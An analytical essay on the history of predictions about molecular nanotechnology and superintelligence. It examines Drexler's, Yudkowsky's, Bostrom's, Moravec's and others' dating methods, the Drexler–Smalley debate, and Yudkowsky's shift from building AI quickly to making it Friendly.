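Yudkowsky made a similar leap in an essay he last revised at about twenty, which Ben Garfinkel quotes at length in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critique of Yudkowsky's forecasting record. Yudkowsky wrote that laboratories could already produce any DNA sequence and turn it into the matching protein, so "100K of information from the future" could specify a protein that led to nanotechnology overnight. He may be right, but people still had to find that information, and a protein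 only 100 amino acids long has about 10^130 possible sequences. His argument shows that a lack of equipment might not be the obstacle, but it doesn't include an estimate of how long the search would take.

Drexler gave dates, but people reported them differently. Peter McCluskey, in *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, reads *Engines of Creation* as predicting assemblers within thirty years, or by 2016. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who reviewed the book when it was new, took the estimate to be under fifty years, or before 2036. In 1995 Drexler and six other futurists made thirty-year predictions. According to one later reader, he expected complete assemblers, revived cryonics patients and uploaded minds by 2026, and did worst of the seven.

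Popular accounts tended to give the earlier dates. Times Higher Education's *Drexler*, a review of a book by the science writer Ed Regis, describes a world perhaps fifteen years away, in which nanosurgeons treat disease by 2010. The reviewer added that chemists and physicists would have to keep up with what people imagined.

### The trend towards smaller devices

Drexler had already given the 2015 date in 1993, two years before the article that Yudkowsky started from, when *Wired* asked 100 prominent technologists to name the wonders of their field. In his answer, which is in Elon University's database of early predictions about technology, he wrote that trends in miniaturization pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", when devices would shrink to molecular dimensions and a million supercomputers would fit in a pocket. The date in the later article probably came from the same trends.

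Others extrapolated such trends to later dates. Patrick Arnett, a researcher at IBM, told Drexler and his co-authors that transistors would reach the atomic scale in "2020 or so" if the trend continued. Yudkowsky remembered a graph of the smallest size at which people could manipulate materials, which reached the size of atoms around 2035. He couldn't check the figure because the web page was gone.

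A small change in the rate of shrinking is enough to produce this spread. Suppose that the smallest features on a chip were 1,000 nanometres wide in 1990, and that an atom is a quarter of a nanometre across. Getting from one to the other takes about twelve halvings:

| Years per halving | Year when features reach atomic size |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2015 |
| 2.5 | 2020 |
| 3.75 | 2035 |

Nobody could be sure the rate would hold for another twelve halvings. It did not, and features on commercial chips were still many atoms wide in 2020.

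A more serious problem with using this trend, explained in Drexler's own book, is that chip-makers deposit and remove atoms in bulk, without controlling where each one goes. According to the 1991 chapter, their challenge is to build smaller, while the challenge in molecular nanotechnology is to build bigger. Drexler and his co-authors compared using chip-making methods for molecular nanotechnology to making wristwatches with bulldozers, and thought those methods could play "at most a supporting role".

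If they were right, even a chip with features one atom wide would not have given anyone an assembler. Drexler combined the two subjects anyway in his 1993 prediction. He took the year from the miniaturization trend, and his design studies gave reason to believe that people could build such devices out of molecules.

### The laboratory results

Yudkowsky didn't rely on the 2035 trend. He thought laboratory results had overtaken it, especially the scanning tunnelling microscope and the letters "IBM" that researchers had spelled out in xenon atoms.

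The microscope has a sharp conducting needle that hovers just above a surface. A small current jumps the gap, and by moving the needle up and down to keep the current constant, the instrument traces the bumps of individual atoms. Researchers soon found that the needle could also move atoms or change them. Two experiments at IBM's Almaden laboratory show how far they had got by 1990:

- In 1988 John Foster, Jane Frommer and Arnett reported that they had fixed an organic molecule to a surface with an electrical pulse. The pulse made a chemical bond, but they couldn't control the molecule's exact position or orientation.
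- In 1990 Donald Eigler's group placed 35 xenon atoms precisely where they wanted them on a nickel crystal. The atoms had not bonded chemically to anything, so the pattern was stable only near absolute zero.

An assembler has to do both at once, which Drexler and his co-authors called "the next big challenge". Yudkowsky believed that researchers had since met it. He wrote that probes able to put single atoms anywhere had recently formed atomic bonds. In the plan, he recalled people arguing over whether mechanical manipulation could ever do this, and added in brackets, "Yes, it's been done."

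Forming one bond was progress, but most of the work remained. An assembler would have to form one correct bond after another in three dimensions, without ruining the earlier ones, and it would have to be very fast. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms. A probe that placed a million atoms every second would need more than a billion years to place that many. Drexler proposed that assemblers build more assemblers, so that vast numbers could work at once. The laboratory probes were large instruments that couldn't build anything like themselves, so progress with them was weak evidence of when that kind of growth would begin.

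Some of his other signs were even weaker. He took news of "artificial atoms" to be the surest sign that nanotechnology was "just around the corner", because they seemed to make ordinary molecular construction obsolete. Artificial atoms are tiny structures that trap electrons so that they behave somewhat like those in an atom, but they don't let anyone control the position of real atoms. He was also impressed that *Time* and *Business Week* now covered a subject he remembered as a "loony dream", but magazine coverage is better evidence of interest than of progress.

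### The probabilities

The probabilities that Yudkowsky gave in the plan are very consistent with one another for guesses in round numbers. A bell curve centred on his original median, 2012, with a standard deviation of 4.4 years, puts 62 percent of the probability between 2007 and 2015 and 95 percent between 2002 and 2020. Yudkowsky gave 65 percent for the first range and 95 percent for the second.

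But the curve is too narrow given what he knew. It allows at most a 5 percent chance of arrival after 2020, and the bell curve version allows about 3.5 percent. When he moved the median to 2010, he didn't say whether the rest of the curve moved too. If all of it moved two years earlier, the chance of arrival after 2020 fell to a little over 1 percent. Yet he had recently cited a trend that pointed to 2035. If he thought there was even a one-in-five chance that this trend was the better predictor, he should have put close to a fifth of his probability after 2020.

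His central date had also moved forward by five years in about six months. In the essay that Garfinkel quotes, his own guess was "no later than 2010", which sounds like an upper limit, whereas the plan gave about even odds that nanotechnology would take longer. He probably didn't mean the phrase so strictly, but a reader could come away from the essay with a much firmer prediction than the plan's.

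Another difficulty was that working out a CRNS date requires measuring the current rate of progress. This is easy enough for chips, but for assemblers there was no series of steadily improving machines to plot on a graph. There were only related experiments in chemistry and physics, and Gubrud had pointed out that nobody was even racing to build an assembler.

### The worry spreads

Yudkowsky was one of many people who feared nanotechnology. Three months after he published the plan, Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* titled "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Ball's *Techno-pipe dreams* recounts that Joy wanted people to hold back from technologies that were too dangerous, even if that meant limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Yudkowsky had much the same fear, but he wanted to outrun the danger with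 AI.

Joy's reputation made the subject harder to dismiss, but his agreement added little evidence about dates because he too had learned about nanotechnology from Drexler's writing.

People also continued to predict after 2000 that nanotechnology would arrive soon. In *The slow road to digital matter*, the physicist Richard Jones recalls that in 2005 Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029. Kurzweil still expected nanotechnology to arrive before superhuman AI, the order that had worried Yudkowsky, although his date for nanotechnology was fifteen years later.

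### Drexler and Smalley

Joy's essay also worried people who were seeking public money for research. One of them was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and the leading scientific spokesman for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American government's funding programme. The Foresight Institute attributes his opposition to Drexler partly to a fear that talk of dangerous nanomachines would threaten this funding. Drexler co-founded the institute, so it was not a neutral source, and Smalley's motives don't affect whether his chemistry was right.

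Smalley set out two objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. The first became known as the "fat fingers" problem. He argued that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to control many neighbouring atoms at once, with a manipulator for each. The manipulators are themselves made of atoms, so there isn't room for enough of them. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom may bond to the manipulator and stay attached.

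Drexler and Smalley debated this in print in December 2003, in an exchange that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler replied that his machines wouldn't need such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, bring molecules together in the right position without gripping every atom. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Drexler said that advanced machines would instead use a dry system, in which rigid tools would bring reactive molecules together. Smalley did not believe that pushing two molecules together would reliably produce the desired reaction.

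Smalley had identified a real gap in Drexler's argument, because the molecular machines in cells are wet and don't prove that dry, rigid ones can work. Drexler had calculations for the dry kind but no working example. Smalley, however, had not shown that every possible arrangement of tools and molecules would fail. Neither man had the experiments needed to settle the question.

Drexler and Smalley were also partly arguing about different machines. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Drexler complains that critics have misunderstood him. He says his proposal doesn't include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object, and he has called "atom by atom" a technically inaccurate popularization. A passage in his *Engines of Creation* also says the technology could not build everything that could exist. This narrower claim is easier to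 defend against Smalley's first objection, but it was the broader version that had frightened and excited the public, and Drexler's own popular writing had encouraged it.

Drexler and Smalley disputed whether the technology was possible, so neither had to defend a date. If Smalley was right, it would never arrive. But Drexler could have been right about everything in the exchange and still have been a century too early in predicting 2015.

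### Money for something else

The investments that had helped persuade Yudkowsky were a poor guide to the date, because people used the word "nanotechnology" for very different work. According to *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990), the word already had at least three meanings a decade before the plan. Howard Craighead, who directed a national laboratory at Cornell, used it for making ever smaller devices with the chip industry's methods. Rick Danheiser, a chemist at MIT, used it for synthetic organic chemistry. The third meaning was Drexler's assemblers.

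Drexler and his co-authors correctly predicted in 1991 that the overlap would cause "considerable confusion". Keiper's *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003) found scientists and engineers still applying the name to two fields, one that might improve the present world and another that might remake or destroy it. The first had most of the support by then. The historian McCray describes American researchers receiving almost a billion dollars a year, while science managers predicted a trillion-dollar international market by 2015. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* distinguished this "evolutionary" work from Drexler's "radical" nanotechnology and expected most of the new products to come from the evolutionary work.

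Even Drexler's own conferences could give the false impression that scientists were at last taking up his programme. The Foresight Institute's meeting of November 1998 was its most prestigious yet, with the Nobel physicist Steven Chu as keynote speaker. But MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) raised the possibility that nanoscience was developing so fast that it would leave Drexler behind.

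Drexler later complained that people had debased the word "nanotechnology" by applying it to work that had nothing to do with manufacturing. By the time he published *Radical Abundance* in 2013, he was calling his goal "atomically precise manufacturing". He had good reason to object, since the public could easily believe that governments were funding his idea when they were mostly funding something else. For a forecaster, an announcement of nanotechnology funding was evidence for an early assembler only if some of the money was going to be spent on building one.

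### What went wrong with the date

One could defend the forecast by arguing that nanotechnology was feasible but nobody funded it. McCluskey once wrote that nanotechnology would probably already exist if there had been credible fears in 2001 that Al Qaeda was researching it, because the American military would then have paid for the research. He later came to think that a frightening threat might not produce the necessary effort, partly because of what he read about the Manhattan Project and how the world responded to COVID.

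Lack of money explains some of the delay, but probably not all of it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who was excited by *Engines of Creation* in about 1990, had stopped believing by 2004 that molecular machines would transform the world. In a July 2026 update to his online notebook *Nanotechnology*, he observes that even researchers whom Drexler inspired ended up with projects much more "wet, stochastic and dirty" than his rigid machines. These researchers had every reason to want Drexler's approach to work, so Shalizi doesn't attribute this to stupidity or closed minds. Their experience suggests that the approach itself was difficult. He still thinks the vision was worth pursuing, and that real nanotechnology might have come later, or never, without it.

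In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Robin Hanson guessed in 2013 that 27 years of work had covered 10 to 30 percent of the distance to Drexler's full version of nanotechnology, with no noticeable acceleration. He put the remaining time at one to three centuries. A constant rate would give about 60 to 240 years, but either range is far from Yudkowsky's estimate. Hanson asked for more expert estimates because his own was just a guess.

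Nobody has tested the physics properly, so it has not been shown to be wrong. Yudkowsky's largest mistake was reading too much into the laboratory results. The trend he remembered would have given him 2035, which is still in the future, but he moved the date 25 years earlier because of a few experiments that each showed one part of what an assembler must do. The funding news then led him to move it slightly earlier still.

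On 1 June 2026, Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) reported a preprint on a new way to place carbon atoms with extreme precision. This made one basic requirement of Drexler's vision look more practical, 36 years after the xenon letters, although the vision as a whole remained "far from reality". John Clark discussed what appears to be the same result in *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades* (2026), posted to a mailing list that descends from the Extropians' own. He explained that scanning tunnelling microscopes had long given complete control over where atoms went, but not over how they bonded. He thought the new paper proved the sceptics wrong. He had decided about four years earlier that AI would come before nanotechnology, which was an old question.

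## Why superintelligence was expected in the early twenty-first century

Forecasters of superintelligence could at least extrapolate from half a century of ever faster computers. Yudkowsky didn't explain the 2020 date for AI in his plan, but several of his contemporaries published their reasoning. Most began by asking when computers would be as powerful as a human brain. Some added that intelligent machines would speed up their own improvement, and a few relied on confidence in their own projects.

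### Bostrom's calculation

In his paper on superintelligence, Bostrom estimated how many operations a brain performs each second. He assumed that it has about 10^11 neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses, the connections between neurons. He also assumed that each synapse transmits about 100 signals a second, each carrying about 5 bits. Multiplying these figures gives 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second.

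Bostrom thought the brain's true computing power could not be much higher than his estimate but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. Moravec had reached a lower figure by a different method. Programmers already knew how to make a robot detect edges, as the retina does. Moravec worked out how much computing this took and scaled the result up from the retina to the whole brain, which gave 10^14 operations per second, a thousandth of Bostrom's figure.

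The fastest computer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom assumed that speeds would double either every 18 months, as in a common version of Moore's law, or every 12 months, as the latest data suggested.

| Brain's operations per second | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004–2008 |
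| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015–2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 (unrounded) | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | – |

His later pair of dates matches the unrounded figure, so he probably rounded only when he wrote the number down.

Errors in estimating the brain's computing power have little effect on the predicted date. Bostrom found that if the precise timing of signals meant ten times as much computing was needed, superintelligence would arrive only three to five years later. Even the thousandfold difference between his estimate and Moravec's changes the date by only ten to fifteen years.

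The rate of growth matters more, and Bostrom trusted Moore's law as a guide for only about fifteen years, until 2012. His later dates fall after that. In a second paper, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) used a more cautious doubling time of two years and still expected computers to reach 10^17 operations per second before 2019. But he started from Blue Gene, a computer that IBM hoped would reach 10^15 around 2005. If he had started from the best computer of 2000, which managed about 10^13, the same doubling time would have given about 2027.

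These dates are all for the world's best supercomputer. Bostrom thought AI researchers might wait up to another decade for a computer as powerful. A full decade's wait would move the dates to 2014–2018 using Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and to 2025–2034 using Bostrom's. This roughly fits the claim in Bostrom's abstract that there was a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the century.

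### The missing program

A computer as powerful as a brain would still need the right program. Bostrom proposed to copy the brain's methods of learning and then teach the machine like a child, with cameras and robot limbs to give it experience. He didn't expect programmers to write down everything an adult knows, which the builders of a system called CYC had been trying to do for over a decade.

Bostrom had some good evidence that the brain's methods might be fairly simple. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use the visual region to read Braille. If one part of the cortex can learn another's function, each part probably didn't evolve its own elaborate program. Bostrom thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, though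 researchers would also need to get its initial structure right.

He made "a wild guess" that discovering all this would take "something like fifteen years", which put the date at 2012. His main reason was that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and had already come a long way.

The guess about software is the weak step in the argument. The ferret experiments are evidence of how much researchers needed to discover, but not of how long that would take. Drexler had the same difficulty when he argued from the laws of physics to a working assembler. If Moravec was right about the brain's computing power, the software guess also matters more than the hardware calculation, because computers would be powerful enough by 2008 at the latest and only the software would be missing.

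Moravec's low figure also depends on progress in software. To run a brain on 10^14 operations per second, programmers would have to replace each group of about 1,000 neurons with a much simpler substitute that did the same job. Bostrom admitted that they might find these substitutes only after building a human-level AI, in which case the first such AI would need the larger computer.

Other forecasters also extrapolated from hardware and then had to decide what to do about software. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records several of their solutions, including one by a forecaster named Waltz, who allowed twenty years for it:

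| Forecaster | Expected date | Assumption about software |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1978) | about 1988 | It keeps pace with hardware |
| Waltz (1988) | about 2037 | It may take twenty years after human-level hardware arrives in 2017 |
| Vinge (1993) | 2005–2030 | It takes many false starts, so hardware must first go well beyond the brain |
| Bostrom (1997) | by about 2033 | Neuroscientists learn enough in about fifteen years |
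| Kurzweil (2005) | 2029 | The necessary understanding grows exponentially |

Moravec's first predicted date was badly wrong. *Timeline of AI timelines* gives it as 2010, a prediction he made in 1988. He meant the year when a supercomputer would match the brain, and he expected personal computers to take about twenty years longer.

According to the same chronology, Kurzweil also predicted in 2001 that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in 2023 and of all human brains together in 2049, and that one cent would buy the power of all human brains in 2059. To get from computing power to an intelligent machine in 2029, he had to assume that knowledge of the brain was growing as steadily as computing power. Brain scanners were improving, but better scans don't necessarily bring a proportionate gain in understanding.

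Vinge also based his range largely on the hardware trend. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain. One minority thought the gap was at most a factor of a thousand. Another thought single neurons might do so much computing that the gap was as large as a factor of ten billion, which would take fifty years to close if computing power doubled every 18 months. Vinge thought that if the gap was that large, hardware progress might stall before closing it, because people could not automate the design of ever more complicated chips, and there would be no Singularity.

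*Excerpts from The Spike*, from a book by Damien Broderick, connects Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 with an assumption that a mind needs hardware a hundred or a thousand times better than existing computers. If hardware had doubled in power every 18 months from 1993, it would have reached that level between 2003 and 2008. Vinge's latest date therefore left more than twenty years for everything else, including software.

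### Machines that improve machines

Good's intelligence explosion argument describes what happens after the first ultraintelligent machine is built, so he had to guess separately when that machine would arrive. In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected that people could then match a baby for many times the money, and the baby Newton for a little more. They could educate that last machine and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes his guess in a review of past forecasts. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he had changed the date to 1993, give or take a decade.

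Yudkowsky combined this sort of feedback with Moore's law. In November 1996 he announced his essay "Staring Into The Singularity" to the Extropians, with an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*). Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes the start of the argument, in which computing speed doubles every two years, then "every two years of work", and then every two subjective years of work.

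Each change of wording adds an assumption. The original observation is about calendar time. The second version assumes that researchers' work causes the doubling and that the same amount of work always produces another one. In the third, the researchers are computers, so when computers become twice as fast, two years of work take one year.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the result a "speed explosion" and traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Once AIs reach human level, their speed doubles after two years, then after one more year, then six months, then three. The total is

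2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After ten doublings, the machines would be 1,024 times their original speed, and infinitely many more doublings would have to fit into the remaining 34 hours. Yudkowsky predicted the Singularity for 2021, which would put human-level AI four years earlier, in about 2017. He still needed to derive that earlier date from the hardware trend.

Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. They could also happen together, for example if every generation of machines were twice as fast as the last and 10 percent more intelligent. He accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but thinks the limits are probably far above what a human brain can do.

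A more practical difficulty is that designing a chip is only part of making one. Bostrom noted that a new chip took about 400 engineers and that a modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion. Suppose that building and testing take six months of each two-year cycle, and that fast-thinking designers can't shorten them. Ten doublings would then take about eight years instead of four, and no doubling could take less than six months. That is still much faster than the twenty years human designers would need, but the rate of progress would never become infinite.

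When Yudkowsky told the Extropians that computer power doubled every two years, the starting point for such forecasts, Eugene Leitl replied that this was not true. He complained that processors were hardly getting faster at fetching data from memory. He expected progress to come in jumps, with a long wait for nanotechnology after chip-makers reached the limits of their methods.

More recent versions of the argument don't require infinite speed or a fixed doubling time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. Like Good, they describe what would follow from such a machine, so predicting when it will exist requires a separate estimate.

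### The Singularity Institute's own date

According to Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the Singularity Institute predicted in 2001 that its own final-stage AI would "reach transhumanity", or become smarter than humans, between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute called this only a guess and warned that it depended heavily on funding.

Yudkowsky later explained that he got the range 2005 to 2020 by starting with his real guess for the Singularity, about 2008 to 2015, and moving both dates outwards until the event seemed unlikely to fall outside them. This is a reasonable way to express uncertainty, but it doesn't explain the original guess.

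The years predicted as most likely were close to the plan's target of 2010, though Yudkowsky had not considered 2010 the most likely date. The institute's founders may have become more confident once they had an organisation and some money. But the target came from his forecast for nanotechnology, which has no bearing on how hard it is to program a mind.

The institute's optimism depended on a belief that a few people with the right theory could build a seed AI. Yudkowsky gave his reasons most fully in a debate with Hanson in 2008:

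- A person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte.
- The principles that scientists had found in the brain did not look very complicated beside a computer operating system.
- Humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees, and he attributed this to a small change in the design of the brain.
- Natural selection is a simple process, yet it produced the human mind.

From this he pictured a small team making a few discoveries and then, in a basement with a modest computer, building a program that could rewrite itself.

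These are good reasons to think that the design of a mind could be compact, but a short program can still take a very long time to find. Natural selection is a simple process, yet it took billions of years to produce human minds. A genome also isn't a finished mind, since a child needs years of experience to become an able adult. Hanson argued that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", the large amount of knowledge an intelligent system needs.

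The institute had little evidence that its own theory was correct. It worked on Flare, a programming language for writing the seed AI. According to its documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language could realistically handle. Yudkowsky also wrote a long design called "Coding a Transhuman AI". Garfinkel, who admits he only skimmed the design, knows of no promising later work that builds on it. By about 2005, Yudkowsky was recruiting for the project based on a newer theory, which he thought would let it manage with fewer people, provided they were brilliant.

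Other people with a favoured approach made similar estimates. In 2007 Peter Voss, who was developing an AI system, predicted human-level AI in less than ten years and probably less than five. According to AI Impacts, he thought other researchers were taking unnecessarily difficult routes and that shortcuts probably existed. Someone who has just thought of a shortcut can easily see which difficulties it avoids, but hasn't yet met the ones it will create.

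### The sceptics and the replies to them

Chalmers thought the history of AI suggested that the largest obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close to finding them. He therefore considered hardware the wrong thing to extrapolate. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Bostrom had already conceded in his 2000 paper that the time needed for software was "harder to analyse in a rigorous way" than the time needed for hardware. He added that this was just as much a problem for people who were sure that AI was extremely far off. He was right, but his reply supports a wide range of dates, not early ones in particular.

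Sceptics could also point to decades of failed predictions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The writer Charles Platt complained that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Vinge mentioned this complaint and responded by naming specific years, 2005 and 2030, so that his "thirty years" could not keep moving into the future.

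Bostrom answered that the early projects could not have succeeded because their computers had "less-than-cockroach" processing power. He adopted Moravec's explanation for why this lasted so long, which was that funding for AI researchers shrank as quickly as computing became cheaper. They used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s but $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, so their computing power stayed at about a million operations per second for several decades. It rose to 10 million by 1993 and passed 100 million in 1997, when machines were beginning to read text and recognise speech.

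This explains why Simon was wrong, but it doesn't explain the error in Moravec's own 1978 forecast as well, because Moravec did take hardware into account. He expected cheap brain-equivalent computers by 1988, but by his later figures, researchers in 1988 had about a hundred-millionth of the computing power they needed. He had either greatly underestimated the brain's computing power or greatly overestimated the growth of affordable computing.

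The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) made a broader case against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Far*. He agreed that superintelligent machines were possible and would even have welcomed some of what Kurzweil hoped for. But he thought researchers should first work on much easier questions that they still could not answer. Mathematicians often know what would count as a solution without having any idea how far away it is. Aaronson said that working on a team of football-playing robots had taught him a great deal about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. If forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or millennia, though he allowed for surprises.

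He had other reasons for not spending his life on the subject. He argued that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one. A few specialists were already worrying about the Singularity, so he could be more useful elsewhere. He also thought that war, environmental damage and stupidity might stop technological progress, whereas Kurzweil treated past disasters as brief interruptions to smooth curves.

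Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that Moore's law was useless for predicting AI, even though he had relied on it in 1996. But he thought Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that powered flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. If nobody can tell how far away the solution is, Aaronson had no basis for saying centuries. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, noticed much the same tension and could think of essentially no goal that people had reached through steady progress over millennia. But the same argument counts against the Singularity Institute's estimate of 2008 or 2010, since its researchers couldn't tell how far away the solution was either.

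### What later experience bore out

Bostrom's hardware dates were very good. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 operations per second by October 2005. Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer, had a theoretical peak of 1.25 × 10^17 in 2016, and in 2018 the American computer Summit sustained 1.2 × 10^17 on a standard test. Japan's Fugaku passed even the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17 in 2020. From the end of 1997 to Summit, speeds doubled about every 15 months, halfway between his two assumptions. (The modern figures count arithmetic on long decimal numbers, so they aren't exactly comparable with signals in a brain.)

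When Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, nobody had a program that could use it to achieve human-level intelligence. Five years later, Vinge (2010) observed that computer hardware was still on track with Moravec's predictions. Bostrom could no longer attribute the absence of human-level AI to weak hardware unless the brain needed more than 10^14 operations per second or researchers could not get time on the best machines.

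The software came from backpropagation, the usual method for training artificial neural networks, which was not what Bostrom had expected. In 1997 he thought the method worked well for up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that, and he hoped neuroscientists would find something better in the brain. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a network of about 650,000 artificial neurons, which they had trained by backpropagation on two graphics processors. Other researchers then used the same basic method to train much larger networks with more data and far more computing power.

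The people who had extrapolated from hardware were partly right, because computing power turned out to matter enormously. Garfinkel considers huge amounts of computing and data central to recent progress. He thinks this fits Hanson's side of the 2008 debate better than Yudkowsky's, although Hanson hadn't foreseen modern neural networks either. Such heavy use of computing certainly doesn't fit the idea of a small team succeeding with a modest computer.

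But Bostrom and Moravec had asked how fast a computer must be to do what a brain does from moment to moment, whereas the new AI usually needed the most computation for training. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. A computer running at a full 10^17 operations per second would need about five weeks for that, and one at Moravec's 10^14 would need about a century. A forecaster in 1997 could have been right about the brain without knowing that training computation was what mattered.

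No seed AI had appeared by 2010, and no Singularity had occurred by 2021. The missed 2021 date doesn't refute the speed-up argument, because AIs had not reached the human level at which the speed-up was supposed to begin. The dates predicted by Kurzweil (2029), Vinge (2030) and Bostrom (the end of the first third of the century) are still in the future.

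## How the urgent task changed from building AI to making it safe

People who expected superintelligence early in the century drew opposite conclusions about what to do. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to build it as quickly as possible. By 2001 he was publishing designs for making it benevolent, and within a few years he thought nobody should build it before working out how to make it safe. In 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the leading AI developer Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down.

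All these positions assume that superintelligence could come soon. They differ over whether people can improve the odds of a good outcome and what else might go wrong while they try.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky described this change in a series of blog posts in September and October 2008. One of them, *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008), explains where his early optimism came from. At nine he read a book by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle that argued against predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He grew up believing that scientists and engineers had raised living standards, and he saw people who feared technology as successors to the opponents of smallpox vaccination. This made him slow to take warnings about AI seriously.

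According to other posts in the series, the belief that mattered most was that if anything was truly right, a superintelligence would discover it and do it. If nothing was truly right, then building one could not be wrong. Even so, in 1999 he had compared the odds of a superintelligence being benevolent to a coin flip, because he didn't know whether the right thing to do included keeping humans alive. But he was confident that the machine would know better than he did, so he saw little point in choosing its goals.

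A small doubt undid this, as he recounts in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. In 2000 it occurred to him that some people might not want an AI to kill them even if life had no meaning. They would have a reason to oppose his project and support a rival that respected their wishes. He couldn't bear the idea of people fighting over the Singularity, so as a contingency plan he began to design an AI that could satisfy them. The Sysop Mind he described to den Otter in March 2000 seems to belong to this stage.

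The contingency plan grew into *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document that the Singularity Institute published in June 2001. In it Yudkowsky argued that an AI would not automatically be selfish or resentful, since evolution had given people those traits and programmers did not need to copy them, but that it would not automatically be kind either. He proposed making Friendliness the AI's highest goal, so that it would pursue everything else, including its own improvement, only as a means to that goal.

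He also expected programmers to make mistakes in describing Friendliness, so the AI would treat their description as evidence of what they meant and accept corrections. If its intelligence suddenly began to increase, it would hold back until the work on Friendliness had caught up.

According to Yudkowsky, having this fallback made it easier to admit that his original reasoning was wrong. Over the next couple of years he went from picturing a superintelligence as a wise being to seeing it as a powerful process that steers the world towards whatever its goals specify, and most possible goals have no place for humans. He concluded that the AI he wanted to build in the 1990s could have killed everyone, regardless of his good intentions.

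His priority changed because he had stopped believing that the outcome was beyond anyone's influence. If the outcome depends on the design, a project that hurries may get the design wrong, and an early arrival is bad because it leaves less time to get it right. He doesn't attribute the change to a later date for nanotechnology or AI.

His view of computer hardware also changed. In 2000 his favourite fallback was a seed AI that relied on the enormous speed of nanocomputers. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, he counted faster computers as a net harm because they let people build an AI with less understanding of how it works and don't help anyone make it Friendly.

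In 2011 Yudkowsky still considered building a self-improving AI the best way to protect humanity's future, but he wanted to solve a mathematical problem first. An AI that rewrites itself needs some assurance that the new version will keep its goals. It might try to get this by proving that the new version's reasoning is sound. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness. An AI that relied on such proofs might not be able to trust even an exact copy of itself, and he didn't know how to design one that avoided the problem.

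### Which technology should come first

Yudkowsky still wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, but only if the AI was Friendly, a condition he had not insisted on in 2000. In the 2008 chapter, he argued that a Friendly AI would help people considerably in dealing with nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would not make an AI any Friendlier, and the computers it made possible would make a careless AI project easier.

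Bostrom had published a similar argument in 2002, in *Existential Risks*, a paper on dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently cripple it. Like Yudkowsky in his reply to den Otter, he thought that people would have to face superintelligence eventually, and that an early one could protect them from other dangers. It could advise on policy and speed up nanotechnology so much that people would spend less time exposed to destructive nanomachines without adequate defences.

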